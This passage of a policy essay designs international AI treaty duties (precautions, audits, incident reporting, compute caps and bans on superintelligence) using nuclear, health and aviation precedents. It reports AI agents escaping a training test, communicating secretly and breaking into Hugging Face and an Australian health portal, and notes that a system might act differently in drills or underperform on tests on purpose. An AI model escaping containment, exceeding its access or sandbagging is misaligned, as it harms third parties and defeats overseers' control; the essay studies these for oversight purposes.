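A safety case for training might claim that the system cannot reach the outside world. The developer would support this by giving evidence for two narrower claims, that the network has no route to the internet and that monitors would catch any attempt to find one. If each safeguard fails one time in a hundred and the failures are independent, both fail together one time in 10,000. But if the failures all come from a single wrong setting that disables both, the risk is still one in a hundred, so an auditor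 should look for common causes of failure before relying on the number of safeguards.

Parts of this duty already exist, mostly as promises by companies. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that OpenAI proposed on 29 September 2026. They covered containment, monitoring and tamper-proof records of what AI agents do, but only during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a system earns rewards for completing tasks. At the time, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced them by 18 November and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public.

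European rules already address loss of control. As Stix and colleagues explain, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI classes it as a systemic risk that developers must assess and reduce. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is a recognised way of complying with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. There may be a gap in how developers cover internal use. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework to show how it meets the code and a Californian law. It applies the framework's process for assessing and reducing systemic risks to models it has released, and to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. The company has other rules for internal work, but a treaty shouldn't leave the choice to the developer.

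To contain its most advanced models, OpenAI now trains them without live internet access. It adopted this policy after its AI agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models look for ways to escape. This gives better evidence of containment than a written description of the network, provided that the models really try.

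Monitoring has produced some of the best evidence so far that precautions can work. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but engineers who already know how an incident happened can easily build an alarm that would have caught it. A second escape, in September, was a fairer test. A model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later. Monitoring caught a failure of containment, which is a good reason to require both. However, both accounts come from OpenAI,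 so an outside auditor should be able to repeat the replay.

These precautions are expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored models, so a company that spent $100 million on running them would pay about $20 million more. A company that bears these costs has a reason to want its rivals to bear them too.

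OpenAI's rule for alarms is also an example of a definite duty. Help Net Security reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests a serious security breach, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An inspector could check from the records whether the company followed this rule. But a system could still run for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. A pause at that point would have been soon enough in July, but perhaps not with a faster system.

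Outside audit is the least developed part. Illinois has passed a law on AI audits, but an American state cannot make promises to other countries. In September, six US technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that, according to the Associated Press, provides for an external auditor as well as internal controls. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. A treaty would have to settle who appoints the auditors, what they may see and who receives their findings, since other governments have little reason to trust an auditor the developer hired.

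### When states judge themselves

Under the 1971 agreement each side assessed its own safeguards, and Japan's reviewers worked mainly from what Japan had written. AI companies have a similar arrangement today. OpenAI decides whether its protections are adequate, an internal advisory group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. A foreign government has no way to tell whether these people are conscientious.

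The best warning sign of lenient review is a long record in which no safety case is sent back. Suppose a competent reviewer would send back about one case in ten. The chance that such a reviewer would approve 40 in a row is 0.9^40, or about 1.5 per cent. A country whose regulator has approved all 40 has either unusually good developers or a lenient reviewer. Developers might also withdraw weak cases before the regulator can reject them, so states should report withdrawn and revised cases along with refusals.

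The simplest remedy is to let auditors from other countries into the laboratory, but governments will worry about spies. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building part of the check into the AI chips. An added processor would issue verifiable statements about what the chip had done. If two rival groups of states didn't trust each other's processors, each could supply one, and the device would lock whenever the two disagreed. Such chips might let a developer show that it had run the required tests, but not that the tests were adequate.

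States would also have to check that nobody had tampered with the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining a random sample of one in 1,000. If n chips had been altered, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999^n, or about 63 per cent for 1,000 altered chips and about 10 per cent for 100. They point out that stealing a powerful model might require altering just one chip, which the sample would almost certainly miss. They therefore want other protections too, including guarded factories, chip registers and help from intelligence agencies. All this would take time to set up, so the first version of a precaution duty will probably have to rely on human auditors.

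### When paperwork replaces safety

A developer can write an excellent safety case for a dangerous system. Britain's air force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people preparing it assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over thirty years. They also left about 40 per cent of the hazards they identified unresolved.

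AI developers could easily make the same mistake, particularly if their staff write the safety case after the company has announced a release date. One sign is that safety cases never change what the developer does. An auditor should ask what the developer did differently because of the last three, and should worry if the answer is nothing. Another sign is that the case for a new model repeats the previous one almost word for word, although the new model can do much more.

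The remedy is to test the safeguards themselves. An auditor might plant a harmless program that behaves like an escaping AI system, without warning the night shift, and time how long the staff take to stop it. The treaty could require this drill twice a year and set a maximum response time. It should also require the auditor to write the strongest case that the system is unsafe, since someone looking for reasons to approve a system will usually find them. Drills are much harder to pass through good writing alone than a review of documents is, but they won't reveal every hazard, and a system might behave differently if it recognised a drill.

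### When standards fall behind

The Commission considered attaching a list of hazardous activities to its articles but decided against it, partly because fast-moving technology would soon make any list out of date. Even a general text is hard to update, as the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety found. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment requiring builders of new plants to prevent long-term contamination outside the site, and owners of old plants to work towards the same goal. In 2015 the parties failed to agree on it and adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

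AI standards will become outdated faster than rules for nuclear reactors. OpenAI announced new requirements for its own training in August, September and November 2026, and a treaty signed that July would have contained none of them. The clearest sign that a standard is outdated is an accident at a laboratory that obeyed every rule. An earlier, harmless sign is that the leading developers routinely do more than the treaty requires.

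Shipping law offers a remedy that states have used for decades. Under the main convention on safety at sea, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties that own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. Governments that do nothing are bound, so a slow parliament cannot delay a new standard for lifeboats. An AI treaty could use the same method for its annex, with a deadline of perhaps three months. The United States and China would probably insist on a veto because together they have so much of the industry, and a drafter may have to concede it.

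A veto would make it more important to include a general duty of due diligence alongside the list. If one government blocked an update, the others could still argue that a careful state would have adopted the new safeguard, because the general standard rises as knowledge improves, even if the annex stays the same. Like Argentina, they would have difficulty proving carelessness, but it would be good evidence if all the other leading laboratories were already using the safeguard.

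## Adding a duty to report incidents

Safeguards sometimes fail, and the first people harmed may live in a country that had no say in choosing those safeguards. If a treaty only bans losing control, a government whose AI system has escaped is already in breach, and it gains nothing under the treaty by warning a hospital whose network the system is about to enter. It may prefer to keep quiet, since a warning would also admit the breach. A reporting duty requires the government to disclose the escape despite that.

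Early warnings let other people protect themselves. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, Polish officials learned of the danger partly from their own instruments. Three days later they began giving iodine to about 18 million people, more than half of them children, to protect their thyroid glands. Iodine works best before exposure or within hours of it, so prompt news from Moscow would have helped. Similarly, a hospital warned about an AI agent spreading through a particular brand of server could disconnect its own servers of that brand.

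A report can also stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. An AI agent that breaks into a power company's computers may leave much the same traces as foreign spies. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, warns that such incidents "could easily be misinterpreted as intentional escalation", and a Chinese scholar whose views appear in the newsletter aisafetychina shares this worry about malfunctions. A report can't prove that a break-in was accidental, but it is fairly persuasive if it arrives before the victim notices the break-in.

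Reports of near misses also help other developers, because several other laboratories may be using the same faulty network setting that let one model out.

The objection to banning accidents has little force against a duty to report them, because governments choose whether to disclose an accident, and many would prefer to keep it secret.

### What a drafter has to decide

A drafter has five choices to make, and a bad decision on any of them can make the duty useless:

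- The trigger is the event that starts the duty. If only actual harm counts, nobody hears about near misses. If any odd behaviour counts, serious reports get lost among thousands of trivial ones.
- The deadline can run from the event, from its discovery or from the end of an investigation. This often matters more than the number of hours.
- The recipient might be the states at risk, all the parties or an international body.
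- The content has to be enough for others to act on, but a full technical account might help a rival to copy the system or attack it.
- Protection limits what others may do with a report against the state, company or employee that made it.

Even a timely report can fail if it goes to the wrong office. In January 1995, Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the crews.

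### Three treaties that require warnings

The 1971 US–Soviet agreement left each side to judge its own safeguards, but it specified when each had to warn the other. Each side had to notify the other "immediately" of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. It also had to do so if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference. Both duties applied only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. For urgent messages, the two governments would use the hotline they had set up in 1963.

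The condition about a risk of war left a lot to the judgement of the country that had the incident. In November 1979, a training program made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack. Officers worked out within minutes that it was false, and Washington does not appear to have alerted Moscow. A few days later, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained about the danger in a letter to President Jimmy Carter. When a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles caught fire off Bermuda in October 1986, Moscow told Washington within about a day. It is hard to tell whether Soviet officials did so because of the 1971 agreement or because of the criticism they had received over Chernobyl.

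That criticism was about how long the Soviet Union took to disclose the accident. The Chernobyl reactor exploded at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, radioactive particles on a worker's shoes set off an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, and the Swedes first looked for a leak in their own reactors. Soviet television announced the accident that evening, nearly 68 hours after the explosion.

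Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl disaster. A state must give notice "forthwith" of a release of radioactive material that has crossed a border, or may cross one, and could matter for radiation safety in another country. It must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency and the states that may be affected when and where the accident happened and what kind of accident it was. It must then report what it knows about the cause, the weather and the likely course of the release, and keep this information up to date. Notification of accidents involving nuclear weapons is voluntary.

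This trigger also leaves states room to stay silent. In autumn 2017, instruments across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, but Russia denied any accident there. The amounts reaching Europe were too small to endanger health, so a government could argue that it had nothing to report.

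The International Health Regulations of 2005 provide a short test for this judgement. A state has up to 48 hours to assess an urgent outbreak. It must ask whether the effect on health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether the disease could spread abroad, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, it must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. States must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox. The WHO can also ask a state to confirm unofficial reports, and the state must send a first reply within 24 hours.

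| Treaty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet agreement, 1971 | A nuclear incident that could create a risk of war | Immediately | The other government |
| Early Notification Convention, 1986 | A release that could matter for radiation safety abroad | Forthwith | States that may be affected, and the atomic energy agency |
| International Health Regulations, 2005 | Two of four warning signs, or a listed disease | 24 hours after the assessment | WHO |

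Covid-19 severely tested the health regulations. An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, reported on the response in 2021. The WHO had picked up the outbreak in Wuhan from public sources on 31 December 2019. It asked China for confirmation the next day and got details on 3 January, more than 24 hours later. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, though the panel thought it could have done so about a week earlier. Many governments then waited through February to see what would happen. The panel concluded that the regulations held back fast action, and it wanted the WHO to be able to publish what it knew about an outbreak without the government's permission.

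A second expert review, of the regulations themselves, found that governments hesitate to report outbreaks because they fear restrictions on travel and trade. The response to the Omicron variant soon supported this finding. South Africa reported the variant on 24 November 2021, and within two days Britain and other countries had stopped flights from southern Africa. South African officials complained that the world was punishing them for good science.

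The health regulations offer the best model for triggering AI incident reports, because officials can answer four short questions before they fully understand an event. The WHO's power to ask about rumours is also worth copying. An AI treaty could let its secretariat question a government whenever a company or a foreign network reported something suspicious, which would make it harder for the government to stay silent.

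### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to warn each other of serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent put the idea to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and that the proposal excluded export controls on chips. The two countries' trade teams then held talks in New York and Washington until 23 September. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng took charge of a new AI dialogue and held its first session.

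Both governments confirmed the plan at the end of Xi's state visit, in statements printed together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term. The Chinese State Council published a nearly identical sentence about "AI incidents". A treaty would need a single term, since a lawyer could argue that an ordinary chatbot is artificial intelligence but not superintelligence. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out at the time, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that neither statement specified which incidents would justify an alert or what an alert would contain.

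Bessent suggested that the talks might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. On 10 November he told an audience in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. About a week later VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the channel was not yet working and that senior officials had mostly been contacting each other directly.

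Bessent and He planned to discuss the channel in Shenzhen, along with safety protocols and testing standards. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that their earlier talks had produced little, and that Washington tightened its rules on remote access to American chips just before the trip. On 19 November, Xi told Trump that their countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In an interview the next day, Bessent drew attention instead to the leaders' pledge on military decisions. Neither government seems to have announced since then that the channel is open. Trump and Xi will have another chance to discuss it at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

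The United States and China have not announced who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared answers to these questions, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

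American experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that quietly read a ministry's files would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. Triolo's seems better for preventing misunderstandings, because a government that finds a foreign AI agent in its files may suspect espionage even if the agent has done no damage.

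The channel may also be fragile. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the AI talks that began in Geneva in 2024 did not continue after the US administration changed, mainly because of how the governments had staffed them. The new dialogue is part of the trade talks, and the current trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). A dispute over rare earths could therefore interrupt warnings about AI. It would be safer to have the warnings handled by technical staff who stay in post and answer messages even when trade relations are bad. Triolo suggested that they could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies.

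### Reporting rules at home

A government can't tell another government about incidents that its own companies haven't reported to it. Triolo therefore thinks both countries should first require their main AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a common threshold for notifying each other.

China has general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, that require some network operators to report within hours. But these rules are about damage to networks and data, so a Chinese laboratory whose agent broke into a foreign computer might decide they didn't apply. In the United States, the reporting rules written for advanced AI come from individual states. The main ones are California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets reporting deadlines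 for companies that sign it.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Loss of control that kills or injures someone; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer; some thefts of a model | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency services office; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police |
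| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same incidents | 72 hours after learning of the incident | An office in the state's financial regulator |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, graded by type of harm | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

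California's triggers for reporting are narrow. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If a system ran outside its developer's control for a month and hurt nobody, the developer would usually not have to report it. The developer must report a model that deceives it to get round its controls, even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

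The American deadlines are also too long for an international hotline. A developer in California could lawfully wait 15 days before telling the state government, which is allowed but not required to inform the federal government. A foreign government that had found the agent in its power grid on the first day would have decided for itself what had happened long before then.

### An AI agent in an Australian health portal

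On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise and it had no evidence of access to individual patients' records. The company discovered the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

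Each due date depends on the day of discovery, so the table below gives the dates for discovery on August 1 and August 31. It applies the deadlines as if each rule covered the incident and required notice to Australia.

| Deadline | Due after discovery on 1 August | Due after discovery on 31 August | Was 10 September in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 and 1986 treaties: at once | 1 August | 31 August | No |
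| California, danger to life: 24 hours | 2 August | 1 September | No |
| EU code, infrastructure: 2 days | 3 August | 2 September | No |
| New York: 72 hours | 4 August | 3 September | No |
| Health regulations: 48 hours to assess, then 24 to notify | 4 August | 3 September | No |
| EU code, cybersecurity: 5 days | 6 August | 5 September | No |
| EU code, deaths: 10 days | 11 August | 10 September | Only after discovery on 31 August |
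| California, and EU code for other harm: 15 days | 16 August | 15 September | Only after discovery on or after 26 August |

OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to tell Australia, so it would have missed every deadline of five days or less. But it probably broke none of these rules. The incident seems to have injured nobody, so California's law would apply only if the model had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. New York's law was not yet in force. The EU code's five-day limit covers cyberattacks, but OpenAI could argue that entering a statistics service was not a serious breach, or that the code did not cover a model in internal training.

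Even if all three rules had applied, OpenAI would have had to report only to authorities in California, New York and the EU. None of these rules requires a developer to tell the country whose computers its system has entered. Australia depended on OpenAI's goodwill, and only an international duty to report would change that.

The longest delay came before any of these deadlines would have started, because OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to notice what its model had done. If the deadline starts only when a company notices an incident, a company that never checks its records may never have to report anything. The obvious remedy is the monitoring required by a precaution duty. A drafter could also start the deadline when a careful developer would have noticed the incident, although two governments might disagree about when that was.

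### Getting states to report embarrassing accidents

Governments may ignore a duty to report accidents that embarrass them. The Soviet Union hid the Chernobyl accident for nearly three days and acknowledged it only after Sweden had detected the fallout, which suggests that governments are more willing to report what others will find out anyway. AI agents that enter foreign computers often leave traces there, so a government that hides such an incident risks being found out. That risk is much lower if the system never left the laboratory.

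Penalizing the accident itself gives states more reason to hide it. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a state $2 billion in embarrassment and lost sales. If the state hides the incident, it has an even chance of being found out, which would cost $6 billion. Hiding then costs $3 billion on average, so the state reports. Now add a fine of $10 billion for any loss of control that other states learn about. Reporting costs $12 billion, while hiding costs half of $16 billion, or $8 billion, so the state hides the incident. If the treaty waives the fine for states that report on time, reporting costs $2 billion again and hiding still costs $8 billion, so the state reports.

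A waiver would weaken the ban, but probably not by much, since even a large fine barely reduced a racing state's risk in the earlier example. Giving up part of that effect seems worth it to hear about accidents in time.

Aviation has the best evidence that protection works. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood their clearance to land. Weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

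The US aviation regulator set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the scheme in 1976. It removes names from the reports before sharing them. The regulator normally waives the penalty for a pilot who reports an unintended violation within ten days. NASA has since received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed who sent one.

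In 2001 Denmark gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment if they reported their mistakes promptly. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, a much larger rise than an increase in danger could plausibly explain.

States that report incidents face risks that pilots don't. A treaty can stop a tribunal from using a report as evidence, but it can't stop newspapers from printing it or customers from leaving. South Africa suffered flight bans even though the health regulations discourage excessive ones. Rivals may also study a report for weaknesses. Triolo told VOA that the US–China channel would last only if both sides could protect sensitive information. The aviation model therefore suits near misses best. Developers could report them anonymously to an international technical body that plays no part in judging breaches. Engineers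 would need protection too, because some will know about incidents that their employers would rather not report.

The American scheme does not protect pilots who commit crimes or break rules on purpose, and an AI treaty should likewise exclude a state that ordered the break-in. A clause along these lines could sit beside the four drafts above:

- E, a reporting duty: "A Party that learns, or has good reason to believe, that an AI system from its territory has entered computers in another State without permission, or is running where its developer cannot stop it, shall notify the States at risk and the secretariat within 24 hours, whether or not harm has occurred. The notice shall describe how to recognise and stop the system. Each Party shall require its developers to inform it within 12 hours of discovery. No Party shall use a timely notice as evidence that the sender has broken clause A,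 unless the sender ordered the act."

The clause's last sentence protects only the notice, so a state that found the intruder in its own records could still complain. Under this clause, Australia would have heard about the Medicare portal in August, within a day and a half of OpenAI's discovery, but would still have known nothing in June or July.

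## Adding limits on development

Precautions make an accident less likely, and reports reduce the harm after it happens. Neither is enough if people can't make the accident unlikely and couldn't recover from it. In that case, a rule has to limit the activity that can cause the accident. Such a limit is the best reply to the objection that nobody wants to lose control of AI, because governments and companies do want to build AI systems and would have to give something up.

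Steven Shavell, the economist who analysed the judgment-proof problem, also distinguished how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. A driver can make pedestrians safer by slowing down or by leaving the car at home. Suppose that training a system more capable than any before it carries a 1 per cent risk of losing control, even after the developer has taken every known precaution. If developers train 50 such systems, they have about a 40 per cent chance of losing control at least once. If they train 5, the chance is about 5 per cent. A duty to take precautions can't lower these risks, because the 1 per cent already assumes that developers have taken them all.

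### Accidents that care cannot prevent

In March 1979, a valve in the cooling system of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators assumed it had closed. They also believed, from another instrument's reading, that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

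The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will produce disasters however careful people are. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. A university has only the first property, since a mistake there usually does no harm for weeks, and a dam has only the second, since it is simple enough for engineers to understand. A nuclear reactor has both, so small faults will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, though they may be rare.

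Extra safeguards don't necessarily help, because they also add parts that can interact. In 1966 a metal plate installed as a safety measure came loose inside the Fermi reactor near Detroit and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow also thought that no organisation could manage a system that was both complex and tightly coupled. Operators of a complex system need freedom to investigate surprises, while operators of a tightly coupled one need to follow orders immediately.

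For each such system, he weighed the harm an accident could do against what people would lose without it. On that basis he wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restrict shipping and some genetic research, and keep aviation while improving it.

Critics replied that some organisations run dangerous systems very well. Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers in the 1980s and found few serious accidents. Carrier crews trained constantly, checked each other's work and let junior sailors stop a landing if they saw a problem. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins questioned Perrow's main example, the accident at Three Mile Island. The same kind of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and the operators there had made a similar mistake, so sharing that news more effectively might have prevented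 the accident. Hopkins also complained that Perrow had no way of measuring complexity or coupling, which makes the theory hard to test because it is consistent with a decade of no disasters as well as a decade of several.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of American nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow. In 1968, for example, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near Thule in Greenland. It had been circling there as a safeguard, to watch over a radar station that would warn of a Soviet attack. If one of its bombs had exploded, the Americans might have mistaken the accident for the start of a war.

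Advanced AI fits Perrow's description fairly well. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found a secret way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face together, and the company learned of it only from the victim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*. AI developers also lack the carrier crews' decades of practice at the same operations. But Perrow's theory does not quantify the risk that remains after every precaution. It supports a limit on AI only when combined with a judgement that the worst accident would be unacceptable even if it were unlikely.

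Scher, Abecassis and colleagues make that judgement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at all intellectual tasks. They think nobody knows how to make such a system pursue human aims, and they argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is far more risk than governments accept from nuclear power.

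### Banning superintelligence

The simplest limit is a ban on the most dangerous product. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. As worded in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, governments would not lift the ban before there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the statement when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered it.

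The two conditions are distinct, since scientists could agree that a system was safe while the public still refused it, perhaps because of unemployment. The statement does not specify how to measure either condition. That is acceptable in a petition, but a treaty would need a named body to decide whether they had been met.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have turned the idea into a bill. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that they introduced it in the Senate on 23 September 2026 and in the House of Representatives the next day. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on other advanced systems, defined as those trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. During the pause, nobody could train or modify a covered system, or deploy one that had not already been released. The pause would last until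 a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before deployment.

According to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill would halt certain abilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI, and commit the United States to seeking international agreements. Individuals who recklessly broke some of the bill's rules could go to prison for up to 20 years.

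Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A lawyer could argue that this covers chatbots already on sale. The bill as introduced covers only systems that surpass people across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. This definition protects current products better, but nobody can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity.

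*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, avoids this problem. It also defines superintelligence by the ability to destroy humanity, but it assumes that anyone who trains a system above set limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector then only has to prove that the training happened.

The bill is unlikely to pass. Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced it, and Trump has issued an executive order that rules out mandatory licences for new models. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

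### Capping computing power

A cap on computing power limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which inspectors can count. Developers run these operations on specialised chips, and models trained with more of them are generally more capable. Scher and his colleagues propose two thresholds. They would ban training a system with more than 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave training below 10²² unrestricted.

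The cap is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4×10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. Their agreement would forbid training another model on that scale, while the Sanders bill, with a threshold ten times higher, would not cover R1. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

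The draft treaty adds detail that a negotiator could reuse:

- Existing models count too. Further training of a model that already exists could use no more than 10²³ operations.
- Developers report in advance. Before a run between the two thresholds, the government must give an international agency the training code and supervised access to the data. If the agency doesn't reply within 30 days, the run may start, though the agency can extend that period.
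- Governments gather the chips. Within 120 days, they must move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared sites that inspectors can visit.
- The agency can act fast. Its director can change the thresholds at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless a council of 15 states approves it.

The limit on unmonitored chips fits the thresholds quite well. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would take about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. A person with a small cluster could therefore do unapproved medium-sized training, but would probably need years to exceed the main cap.

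A cap weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer that obeyed the cap could, after five years, train a system that would take 243 times the cap to train today, or about 2.4×10²⁶ operations. Progress might slow under the agreement, since researchers would have less computing power for experiments, but single discoveries can cause sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave about two years' worth of progress by itself.

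For this reason they would also ban research that makes general AI systems more capable. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could interview those people and protect whistleblowers. This is the most intrusive part of the plan, and they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They also concede that a government could abuse its powers to track chips and researchers, but they think the greater danger is that a handful of people end up controlling a superintelligence.

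### Limits that start when a system fails a test

A conditional limit lets developers continue until a test or an incident shows that they should stop. Under the draft treaty, the agency could pause a training run if monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and keep it paused until the agency judged it safe to continue.

A limit that applies only to unsafe systems is easier for states to sign, because a government that thinks its systems are safe expects never to have to stop. It also gives developers a reason to do safety research, since a safe system can stay in use.

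But a test for dangerous abilities has to detect them in time, and Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when a system will acquire one. Once someone has trained such a system, inspectors have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains another, and somebody may already have copied it. A capable system might also deliberately do badly on the test.

The following table compares the forms.

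| Limit | When it applies | What it forbids | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | At once | Developing superintelligence | After scientific consensus on safety and public support |
| Sanders bill, ban | At once | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Never |
| Sanders bill, pause | At 10²⁵ operations | Training, modifying or newly deploying advanced systems | When a new department is staffed and has written rules |
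| MIRI researchers' cap | At 10²⁴ operations | Larger training runs, and some research | When states judge that AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |
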